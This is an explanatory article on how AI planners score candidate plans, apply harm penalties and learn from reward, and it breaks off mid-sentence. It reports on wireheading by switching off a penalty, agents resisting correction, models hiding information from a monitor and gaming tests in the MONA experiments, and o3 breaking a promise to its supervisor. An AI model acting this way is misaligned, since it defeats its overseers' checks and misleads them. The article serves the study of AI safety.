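# Positive and negative ratings of plans inside AI planners: how they work and how they fail

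## The parts of a planning agent

A planning agent is an AI system that decides what to do by predicting where several courses of action would lead, giving each one a number, and carrying out the one with the best number. Chess programs have worked this way for decades, and many experimental robots now do too. The component that makes these decisions is the *planner*. A *candidate plan* is a course of action that the planner is considering but has not begun.

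A planner passes over plans that score badly, so designers might be able to make an agent safe by giving harmful plans low scores and considerate plans high ones. This works only if the scores are also right for plans that nobody foresaw, including those the planner finds because it is searching for high scores. How hard this is depends on how the agent produces the scores and how it uses them.

### The planning loop

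TD-MPC2 is a planner for simulated robots that has all the usual parts, and a lot of later work builds on it. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) tested it on 104 tasks, such as walking and picking up objects.

At each step, the agent draws a batch of candidate action sequences, all of the same fixed length, from a bell-shaped probability distribution. It adds some from a *policy prior*, a network that has learned which actions tend to turn out well. A *world model*, which has learned to predict what follows from the agent's actions, then computes the series of states each sequence would produce. These states are compressed lists of numbers; TD-MPC2 does not generate images of the future. The planner scores each predicted series of states and shifts its distribution towards the action sequences that scored best, so that the next batch resembles them.

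After a fixed number of such rounds, the agent carries out only the first action of its plan. It then observes the result and plans again, starting from the rest of the old plan. Control engineers call this model predictive control. Meanwhile, the agent learns by storing what happened and using that record to correct its predictions of the next state and the rewards.

Many robot planners replace the weighted shift with a simpler rule, the cross-entropy method, which keeps the best-scoring sequences of each round (the "elites") and fits the next distribution to them. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) point out that in the released planners they studied, the robot ends up executing the average of the elites, which the planner never scores. This seldom matters much for reaching a goal, but it could matter for avoiding harm, since the average of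 a plan that swerves left around a person and one that swerves right is a plan that drives straight toward the person.

### Reward, value, rating and valence

*Task reward* is the number that a training process gives for what actually happened, such as a point for each metre that a robot walks. The training process uses it to adjust the agent. A *value function*, or critic, is a learned forecast of the rewards still to come. Hansen and colleagues train theirs towards the target

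$$q_t = r_t + \gamma\,\bar Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}),$$

that is, the reward just received plus a slowly updated copy of the agent's own forecast from the next state, which a factor γ (at most 1) discounts for being later. A value function is therefore a forecast of reward and of nothing else. If the reward takes no account of some kind of damage, neither does the forecast, except where the damage later costs reward.

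A *plan rating* is a number that the agent assigns to a candidate plan or action before carrying it out, in order to select or reject it. The component that produces the rating is the *rater*, which some authors call a grader or evaluator. Reward, by contrast, comes after the action and changes the agent itself. People confuse the two because planners often use a value function, which is derived from reward, as a rating.

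*Valence*, a term from psychology, means how good or bad a thought, action or plan is rated. Here it refers to a functional signal and doesn't imply that a machine feels anything. In designs modelled on the brain, the planner keeps a thought with positive valence, which can then lead to action, and replaces a thought with negative valence. Such a planner can consider options one at a time ("I could go to the gym; or the café instead") and keep whichever is rated better, without having to list and rank them.

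For a planner that does compare a batch, the basic score of a plan of H actions is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,\hat r_t \;+\; \gamma^{H}\,\hat V(s_H)\;-\;\lambda\,\hat h .$$

The hats mark predictions. The first of the two terms in TD-MPC2's score adds up the rewards the agent expects along the way, and the second is the value of the state in which the plan ends. Without the second term, the planner would ignore everything after the last step, because it looks only H steps ahead. Increasing H instead would make the later predictions less reliable, because a world model's errors compound with each step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives this as the weakness of PETS, an earlier planner that has no final value and so needs a longer horizon to capture distant reward.

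The third term, the *harm penalty*, is the predicted harm ĥ times a weight λ (lambda) that the designer sets. If ĥ is a probability, λ is the number of points a plan loses when harm is certain.

### An example: cutting a computing bill

Suppose a firm asks an agent to reduce its computing costs, and the planner generates three plans. Plan A deletes idle test servers, Plan B deletes backups that nobody has opened, and Plan C renegotiates the contract with the supplier. The task score below combines the first two terms of the formula.

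| Plan | Task score | Probability of harm | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete idle test servers | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B: delete unopened backups | 9 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| C: renegotiate the contract | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Without a penalty, B wins because backups add to the monthly bill and do nothing to reduce it. With λ = 10, the planner subtracts 8 points from B's score, leaving 1, and A wins.

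The choice between plans depends on the weight λ. A and B tie at λ = 3.75, so a designer who thought 3 was prudent would still lose the backups. Even a λ of 10 doesn't rule out dangerous plans, because a plan as dangerous as B with a task score of 15 would score 7 overall and beat A. The estimated probability of harm matters as much as the weight. If the rater had put B's at 0.2, B would have scored 7 and won. A planner that searches through thousands of plans has thousands of chances to find one whose harm the rater underestimated.

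### Where a rating can act

The table shows how a rating affects the final comparison of plans. A rating can also affect which plans the agent generates and which it drops before that comparison.

The humanoid-robot planner in *WB-RSI* (November 2026) rejects some actions before predicting their results. It builds a small set of candidate actions and drops any that would take the robot outside its workspace or that match an entry in a store of known failures. The world model then predicts camera images only for the remaining actions, and a scorer uses these to estimate progress, such as how high the robot has lifted an object. In the firm's case, the equivalent would be a rule against deleting anything labelled as a backup. The planner would drop B before working out its 9 points, so no task score, however high, could save it. But a rule catches only what it describes, so this one would miss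 the same files in a folder called "old_archive". If no candidate passes *WB-RSI*'s later checks, a general-purpose AI model uses the current images and the history of the episode to choose an action. Strict filters will send more decisions to such a fallback, so a designer who adds them should examine it closely.

The value function also affects which plans the agent considers, which is easier to overlook. In TD-MPC2 the policy prior learns to propose actions with a high forecast value, so actions that the value function rates highly turn up more often among the candidates. *DPMPC* (2026) describes the same arrangement in more recent planners, in which the agent uses its learned policy to contribute further candidates rather than executing it directly. If a designer subtracts harm only in the final comparison and leaves the forecast alone, the prior will keep proposing plans like B. Even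 a correct penalty can reject a bad plan only if the candidates include one that scores better. If A and C were removed from the table and the only alternative to B were to do nothing, for 0 points, B would still win with 1 point and the agent would delete the backups.

In planners that search in rounds, these places are hard to separate because the score used for the final choice has already shaped the candidates. Zhang and Li measured how much each contributes by running the planners' candidate action sequences in simulation. They used two released world models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, which score a plan by how close its predicted outcome comes to an image of the goal. In PointMaze, where the planner must steer a ball to a target, they ran JEPA-WM with a small search (5 rounds of 64 candidates). At least one of the final candidates succeeded in 90.3% of episodes, the top-scored one in 56.2%,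 and a randomly drawn one in 34.0%. With the full search (30 rounds of 300), the top-scored candidate succeeded in 75.7% of episodes and a random one in 76.9%, so the score helped by guiding the search and the final selection added no further benefit.

When the planner could also observe and replan after each action, success rose to 91.0%. This is reassuring for robots that push balls, but much less so for preventing harm. An agent can replan after a wrong turn, but not after an irreversible action such as deleting a backup. A harm rating therefore needs to be right before the first such action, and a high success rate on tasks is poor evidence that it will be.

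Zhang and Li also traced the source of the errors by scoring the outcome each candidate actually reached instead of the predicted one. Their measure runs from 0 (the planner always picks the best candidate) to 1 (no better than chance). In PointMaze, the figure for JEPA-WM fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so nearly all of the error came from the world model's predictions. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into position, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so the score itself was at fault. A harm penalty can fail in either way. The agent may not foresee that the backups will be needed, or it may foresee this and rate it as unimportant.

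### Which systems plan by search

The clearest cases in 2025 and 2026 are robots with world models. Meta released one such model, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025. According to Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025), the company trained it on 62 hours of robot data and then ran it on a robot arm in unfamiliar surroundings, where an operator sets a task by supplying an image of the desired result. The Robot Report says the system generates candidate actions and evaluates them by their predicted outcomes, using a series of intermediate images for harder tasks.

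More recent systems vary these parts. *LaLa-World* (2026) describes candidate actions in words before predicting their results, and was evaluated on six simulated datasets and one from real robots. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) predicts how points in a three-dimensional scene will move, searches for the action sequence with the lowest geometric cost, and executes only the first part before searching again.

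None of these scores includes a term for harm. V-JEPA 2 and *LaLa-World* compare where a plan ends with where it should end, so a cup knocked over on the way counts only if it changes the final picture. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), a robot-control system, has something more similar to a harm penalty. It keeps several value functions and lowers a plan's final value when they disagree. This penalizes uncertainty, but at the same point in the score where a harm penalty would apply.

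Game engines are the older example. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, combines reinforcement learning (adjusting a system according to the rewards its actions earn) with a search through a tree of possible moves. However, Zhang and Li cite earlier work on MuZero, a successor that learns its own model of the game, in which searching when choosing an action improved performance only slightly in most environments.

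### Language-model agents

The most widely used AI agents work differently. They are built on language models, which produce text one piece at a time, and they act when that text contains a command. If asked to cut the firm's bill, such an agent may write out plans A, B and C and argue for one of them, but the program need not store ratings of 6, 9 and 5. Training usually doesn't supply a forecast that could serve as a rating either. Millidge (2026) notes in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* that reinforcement learning for language models does without the value functions, tree search and imagined rollouts of earlier systems; researchers have tried adding value functions, and the results were worse. Designers who want such an agent to rate plans generally have to add a rater, such as a second model that evaluates each command before it runs.

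Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026) that language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text. In his view, they mostly do not choose their actions by reinforcement learning and search. Imitation gives a model feedback on every word, while a long attempt at a task may produce only one signal, success or failure. Byrnes estimates that even if reinforcement learning took half of the computing power, it might supply 0.01% of the information. Models also still reason in largely readable language, which reinforcement learning alone gives them no reason to do. And in one experiment, a model without reinforcement learning could generally solve the same problems as its trained counterpart, given a thousand or so attempts. Byrnes grants that the experiment is old and used open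 models, and that going from one success in a thousand to nine in ten matters enormously in practice.

Millidge gives reinforcement learning more weight because the little information it provides is about success at the task, which is what developers want, whereas most of what imitation teaches is irrelevant to that success. Strong gains can appear within ten training steps. Millidge agrees, however, that this works only on a model that imitation has already made capable. Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the dispute has no general answer because it depends on whether the starting model can already produce a full solution occasionally and whether it has the separate skills that a solution requires.

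For safety, the share of abilities may be the wrong measure. As one reader objected to Byrnes, a model's goals could take up very little information and still matter most. Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning affects those goals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught some copies of each version that the grader, the process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, and taught other copies that it rewards honesty. They then set a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when taught that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were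 40% and 24%. The late version behaved much as if it were rating its options by how it expected the grader to score them, but the researchers measured only behaviour and did not look for a component that computes such a rating.

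## How a plan rating differs from a task reward

Designers can subtract a harm penalty from the reward during training, rather than from the scores of candidate plans, so that the agent gradually becomes less likely to cause harm. But rewards and ratings fail in different ways, and designers who confuse them can build an agent whose best plan is to switch off its own penalty.

### Before and after the act

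Because a reward comes after the act, it can't teach the firm's agent to leave backups alone until the agent has already deleted some. A negative rating of the plan could stop the agent before it deletes any.

A plan rating gets weaker feedback than a task reward. When the planner rejects a plan, nobody learns what the plan would have done. If the rater wrongly rates deleting idle test servers as bad, the agent never deletes one, so no experience corrects the mistake. If the rater wrongly approves a harmful plan, the mistake is discovered only when the plan does harm.

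A plan rating can also be wrong in more ways than a task reward. A reward is based on something that has happened, so it is wrong when a sensor misreports the event or when the designers chose to reward the wrong thing. A rating is based on a prediction, so it can contain both of those errors as well as any mistake the world model makes about what the plan will lead to. A single wrong rating can decide an irreversible action, while a single wrong reward among many thousands barely changes an agent. But a reward that is consistently wrong does more lasting damage, because training builds the error into every later choice.

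In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes an agent that learns from reward and plans with a world model as an agent with desires, plus a little demon that manipulates those desires. In this analogy, the plan ratings are the desires, and the demon uses the reward to decide which way to push them. The agent acts on its current desires, even if the demon will later change them.

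### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner, an AI-safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained agent will not necessarily pursue reward itself, even though textbooks often define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal. A reward strengthens the computations that led up to it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it drops litter in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to repeat what it was doing just before, which was recognising litter, reaching for it and finding the bin. None of those computations concerned the button, so if the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no trained tendency to seize it. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less litter would reach the bin.

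Some learning algorithms provably converge on the behaviour that earns the most reward, but Turner argues that the proofs require far more exploration than any real agent could survive. Training also selects as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward as for reward itself. If the rewarded goal is the only red object around, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. This answers a different objection, that training must favour agents that pursue reward because it selects agents that collect it.

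Turner made this argument about methods that adjust an agent's tendencies directly, without a search through predicted outcomes. The argument is weaker for a planner that adds up predicted rewards. If the litter robot were such a planner, and its world model correctly predicted that pressing the button produces reward, the plan to press it would score well no matter which habits training had strengthened.

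The argument is also weaker for language models, as Turner has acknowledged. They have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022 but still does not expect ordinary training to produce it. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model edited its own reward function in well under 1% of trials. The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues are less reassuring, because the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about its grader, though a model can try to please a grader without trying to tamper with it.

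### Plan D: switching off the penalty

In a planner, designers can decide how the agent scores plans that would change its own ratings. The computing-bill example could include a fourth option, plan D, which switches off the harm penalty and then deletes the unopened backups. If the switching itself costs and saves nothing, D has the same task score as B, 9, and the same probability of harm, 0.8. The weight λ is 10.

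One kind of agent scores a plan by forecasting the ratings it will give as the plan unfolds. The penalty will be off by the time the agent deletes the backups, so the forecast for D is 9 − 0 = 9. Another kind applies its current ratings to the events it predicts, and gives D a score of 9 − 10 × 0.8 = 1.

| Plan | Agent that forecasts its future ratings | Agent that applies its present ratings |
|---|---|---|
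| A: delete idle test servers | 6 | 6 |
| B: delete unopened backups | 1 | 1 |
| C: renegotiate the contract | 5 | 5 |
| D: switch off the penalty, then delete the backups | 9 | 1 |

The forecasting agent chooses D and the firm loses its backups, even though the rater was right about the backups all along. D is no better than B for the other agent, which chooses A.

Choosing D is a form of *wireheading*. The term alludes to experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre, forgetting to eat and sleep. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) described the alternative, an *observation-utility agent*, which uses its current goals to judge every plan, including plans to change those goals. Dewey credited the idea to Nick Hay's 2005 work. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) calls the failure in Plan D "the easy problem of wireheading" because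 judging plans by current goals is enough to remove the incentive to wirehead.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same idea under the name *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. Write R(S; Θ) for the reward that a function with settings Θ gives to a state S of the world. In the firm's case, Θ would include the weight λ. At step k, the two agents maximise

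$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)}_{\text{future ratings}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)}_{\text{present ratings}} .$$

The two sides differ only in a subscript. On the left, each future state S_t is evaluated using the settings in force at time t, which the agent may have altered by then. The right side uses the settings in force now, at step k, which no later action can change.

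A planner can end up on the left by accident. If the designers subtract the penalty from the reward and train a critic on the result, the critic learns to forecast the penalties the agent will actually receive. If some training episodes have the penalty off, the critic can learn that deleting backups brings no penalty in those conditions. Designers avoid this by keeping the penalty out of the critic and having the current rater compute it from the predicted events.

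### Planning for a change of ratings

Planners that look several steps ahead also have to predict their own later choices, which they may make after their ratings have changed. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent. A *TI-considering* agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) predicts that its later choices will follow its later ratings. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its present ratings will govern all its later choices, even when they will not.

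This difference can determine whether an agent keeps a penalty. Suppose running the harm rater costs the firm money, so switching it off saves half a point. The agent can then delete the test servers and also switch off the rater, for 6.5 points instead of 6. Suppose also that the agent will choose between A, B and C again next month. The TI-ignoring agent expects to choose A again, so it compares 6.5 + 6 with 6 + 6 and switches the rater off. The TI-considering agent predicts that without the penalty it will choose B next month, which is worth only 1 by its present ratings. It compares 6.5 + 1 with 6 + 6 and leaves the rater on.

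The same foresight gives a TI-considering agent a reason to resist correction. Everitt and colleagues show this in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects it if the agent visits the user's square, and the agent can also change the rewards itself by standing on certain other squares. An optimal reward-maximiser makes both rewards positive and collects everything. An optimal TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks, because its current reward function gives a low rating to a future spent gathering diamonds. An optimal TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

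A designer therefore has to choose between an agent that protects its ratings from accidents and one that lets people change them. If the firm decided to raise λ above 10, a TI-considering agent would have a reason to obstruct the change.

The result for TI-ignoring agents assumes that the reward depends only on the state of the world and that the agent's reward settings do not directly affect that state. The costly rater breaks the second assumption, because switching it off changes the bill. Everitt and colleagues give another case, an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. They use causal diagrams to identify the incentives of ideal agents and do not measure what trained systems do.

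They also analyse agents that treat the user's true wishes as unknown and each correction as evidence about them. Such an agent can plan for corrections without resisting them. But it has an incentive to gather more evidence, and might forcefully interrogate the user to get it. It may also ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative.

### What present ratings leave open

Using present ratings stops the planner from gaining anything by changing the rater, but it doesn't correct a rater that was already wrong. An underestimate of harm that lets B win would also let D win.

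The agent can also interfere with the information that reaches the rater. Demski imagines a system that has learned from examples to recognise successful bridge-building through a camera. Playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera would satisfy the current classifier, so even an observation-utility agent has a reason to do it. In the firm, the agent could relabel the backups as test data and then delete them. A rater that relies on labels would not detect the harm and would give the plan 9 points.

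Demski considers applying the classifier to the world model's representation of events instead of to the camera image, so that a video of a bridge isn't mistaken for a real one. But people have to label the training examples, and "situations that people labelled as bridge-building" fits those examples at least as well as the intended concept. More examples cannot separate the two, because people would have to label the same situation as both bridge-building and not bridge-building.

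A plan can also get a high rating through persuasion. If the rating measures how much people like the result, a plan to convince the finance director that the backups are worthless may score well by present ratings. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading. Approval-directed agents, which choose the action their present overseer would rate highest, are one attempt to solve it.

Humans are some evidence that intelligent agents can judge plans by their present ratings. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, argues that human brains are more or less observation-utility agents, and that plenty of people would refuse to wirehead. They judge that future by what they care about now. The rats' behaviour shows the limit of this protection, since they had already felt the current. Once an agent has tried tampering, even by accident, the reward can raise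 its rating of tampering, so its present ratings may then favour doing it again.

### Rewarding the means to an end

A good plan rating gives credit for useful preparation, but if a task reward does the same, the agent may keep preparing forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) introduces the problem with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she dislikes the taste of vegetables and chooses them for her health, they are a means to that end. An assistant that concludes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables, when it should look for healthier ice cream.

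The main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a *common state*, where it gets no points. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an *instrumental state*, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move to the *terminal state*, where it gets M points and then returns to the common state.

If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, so a full round lasts about 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Staying in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

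Suppose the designers' reward function is right everywhere except in the instrumental state, where it gives M/20, or 5 points. Under this function, completing rounds earns (100 + 5)/102 = 1.03 points per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there and never collects the prize again. A much smaller error would have the same effect, because staying scores higher whenever the mistaken reward exceeds 0.99 points, which is less than 1% of the prize.

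A correct value function must treat the instrumental state as valuable, because the prize is one step away. The table gives each state's value relative to the common state, followed by a reward function that mixes 97% of the true reward with 3% of the value.

| State | True reward | Value | 97% reward + 3% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Terminal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

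When a planner uses the value function correctly, it counts value once, for the state in which the plan ends. In the instrumental state, it compares −1 + 99.0 for moving on with −1 + 97.1 for staying, and it moves on. Reward arrives at every step, so an agent can collect it repeatedly. Under the mixture in the last column, staying earns 1.9 points per step and completing rounds earns 1.0, so the agent stays. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, makes the agent stay if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

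Such mixtures can arise by accident when developers learn a reward function from human choices. A common method shows people two clips of behaviour and asks which they prefer. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people judge a clip by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V_*(s_T),$$

the rewards within it plus the value of the state in which it ends. The standard method assumes that they judge only the rewards within the clip, so it attributes their hopes for the future to the reward. If each clip shows a single step, both clips start from the same state, the comparisons link all the states and the data are unlimited, the method recovers the value function itself, up to a constant. Longer clips give a mixture.

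Something like this has happened in video games. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on reward functions learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned function gave reward for being close to the goal, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The proof covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the real goal is hard to achieve repeatedly and a valuable step towards it is easy to repeat but brings little reward in itself. In one of their hypothetical cases, people want to shut down an agent. If the agent is rewarded for steps towards shutting down, it may get more reward by staying on and repeating them.

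For ratings of harm, the risk is in rewarding precautions. A firm that adds a point to the reward each time its agent asks staff before deleting something may get an agent that asks constantly. An older remedy, from Ng and colleagues (1999), is to add reward for each increase in a state's estimated value and subtract it for each decrease, so that an agent gains nothing overall by going in circles. This requires the added rewards to track changes in value, and approximations can fail. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues (2024) in which agents did poorly on learned approximations of a reward that would have been safe if exact.

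### Training on foresight: MONA

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method that makes the reward more like a plan rating. An overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be, without seeing what comes of it, and training uses that judgement in place of later results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed it at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step i to increase

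$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards of all later steps. MONA replaces the second part with the overseer's approval:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i).$$

Suppose that during training the agent happens to carry out Plan D, switching off the penalty and then deleting the backups. Ordinary training credits the switching with the 9 unpenalised points that followed. Under MONA, the switching earns only the overseer's rating of it as a step towards a lower bill, and a sensible overseer would see no use in it, even without recognising the whole scheme. MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns undeserved reward through several actions that would not earn it separately.

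Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. Both methods received the same feedback but differed in how far later rewards influenced the training of earlier steps.

In the first setting, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

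The second setting involved loan applications. The same model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost no mentions of it. The model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's debt-to-income ratio as very low, but stressed how little disposable income an English teacher with identical finances had left. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, but the MONA-trained model's did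 not. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

The monitor seems to have made little difference. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

*Camera Dropbox*, the third setting, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and score twice, whereas MONA's agent pushed in one box. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with heavy noise, they found a horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

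The protection depends on not basing the approval on outcomes. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used its score as the approval for the summary. The trained model learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy through the summary's tone, and the hack returned. A similar problem could arise if the overseer relied on a very accurate forecaster, which might detect the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score without revealing the reason.

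MONA also does not stop hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The agent also still has an incentive to make an action look good to the overseer. Designers therefore have to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies whose point the overseer can't see. AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could hardly have produced it. For this reason, they did not recommend the method for the systems of January 2025, whose risks they considered limited. Their experiments do not show how much MONA would hurt performance on useful work, because the extra reward it missed in these settings came from the hacks.

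A later study, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), examined what happens when a trained model supplies the approval. It first confirmed the original MONA result using data the MONA team had released, without repeating the training. Ordinary training led to the hack in 91.5% of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA with perfect approval led to the hack in 0% and to the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

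Heath then replaced the perfect approval with the difference between the outputs of two simple classifiers, one estimating the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of a hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations had only one run. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacks may reflect too little training or approval too weak to teach the task. Longer training could bring back the intended behaviour, the hack or both.

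## Lowering the score of actions a classifier judges immoral

The simplest way to give an agent a harm rating is *policy shaping*. Designers train the agent on task reward and add a classifier that scores each action for immorality. If an action's immorality score is too high, the agent subtracts a penalty from that action's estimated value. Most of the agents in this section rate one action at a time, so they look ahead only through the value function, which predicts future reward.

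### The penalty

Write Q(s, a) for the reward that the agent forecasts if it takes action a in situation s, and f(a) for the classifier's immorality score, from 0 to 1. Policy shaping replaces Q with

$$Q'(s,a)=\begin{cases}Q(s,a)-\lambda & \text{if } f(a)>\tau\\ Q(s,a) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where τ (tau) is a threshold that the designer chooses. In the computing-bill example, the penalty grew with the probability of harm, so Plan B lost 8 points. With a threshold, an action loses all of λ or nothing.

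Suppose a character in a text game needs a key that hangs behind a shopkeeper. The agent picks each action at random with probability proportional to e raised to the action's score, so it strongly favours high scores. The numbers here are invented, with λ = 10 and τ = 0.39.

| Action | Q | Immorality score | Q′ | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the key | 4.2 | 0.88 | −5.8 | 73.7% | 0.01% |
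| Ask for the key | 3.1 | 0.12 | 3.1 | 24.5% | 93.1% |
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 6.9% |

The penalty turns the theft from the most likely choice into an action with about one chance in 8,000 of being chosen, which is close to a ban. But if the classifier flags every available action, they all lose the same 10 points and their order does not change. The agent then favours whichever action scored highest before the penalty, even if that is a murder and the alternative is a petty theft.

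### Jiminy Cricket

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) introduced this form of the method in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* They tested it on 25 text adventures from the 1980s, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling every morally significant event.

Each label has three parts: whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and a degree from 1 to 3. Killing a person is bad for others to degree 3, theft to degree 2 and lying to degree 1, while saving a life is good for others to degree 3. A failed attempt is rated one degree lower, with a minimum of 1. A label marks an act as bad in itself, even if something else might justify it. The games' own scores are a poor moral guide, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral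 when human experts played for the maximum score.

The researchers used these labels to evaluate the agents, but the ratings came from RoBERTa-large, a language model they had trained on everyday moral judgements. It received only the word "I" followed by the action, as in "I steal key." They set the threshold so that the model would wrongly flag 10% of harmless actions, and set λ at 10. For comparison, they ran an *oracle*, a version that used the games' true labels to decide which actions to penalise.

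| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Penalty in the reward, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Penalty in the reward, oracle | 1.26 | 3.64% |

An episode's immorality score is the sum of the degrees of all harms to others over at most 100 actions. The classifier reduced immorality by 39%. The paper also gives a figure of 64%, but its tables do not support it. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, but *Starcross* and *Moonmist* account for about half of the total reduction.

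The oracle removed nearly all the immorality with the same formula and penalty, so the weak part was the classifier. This is unsurprising, since RoBERTa answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly.

Subtracting the penalty from the reward instead, so that it came only after the act, worked less well, even with perfect labels. The comparison isn't clean, though, since the reward penalty was only 0.5 points. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that the reward penalty has an advantage, because it comes after the consequences are known and some acts are wrong only because of their consequences.

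One variant multiplied λ by the classifier's score instead of applying a threshold, which slightly lowered the score of every action. Immorality rose to 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08%, probably because small errors in the classifier's scores now affected every choice. Another variant used a rater trained to judge how pleasant a situation is. It allowed more immorality overall (2.44) but less of the gravest kind (0.040 per episode against 0.054). A designer who cares mainly about catastrophes might therefore prefer a rater that does worse on average.

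Lowering the scores of actions judged immoral barely reduced the agents' performance in these tests, but the agents completed less than 4% of a game on average. The human experts who finished the games accumulated an average of 14.12 points of immorality, even though their routes included few unnecessary immoral acts. A more capable agent with the same ban would therefore probably have got stuck before finishing.

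### MACHIAVELLI and shaping after training

In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark of 134 text games in which the agent chooses from written options. Its labels cover more than 572,000 scenes and record violations such as deception and killing, losses to other characters' well-being, and gains in the agent's own power. Pan and colleagues also built an *artificial conscience*, which applies the Jiminy Cricket penalty during training, with a separate weight for each of those three kinds of harm. Its classifier reads the scene as well as the action.

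Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested whether designers could add a conscience after training instead. They took agents trained only on reward in ten of the games and mixed two sets of probabilities:

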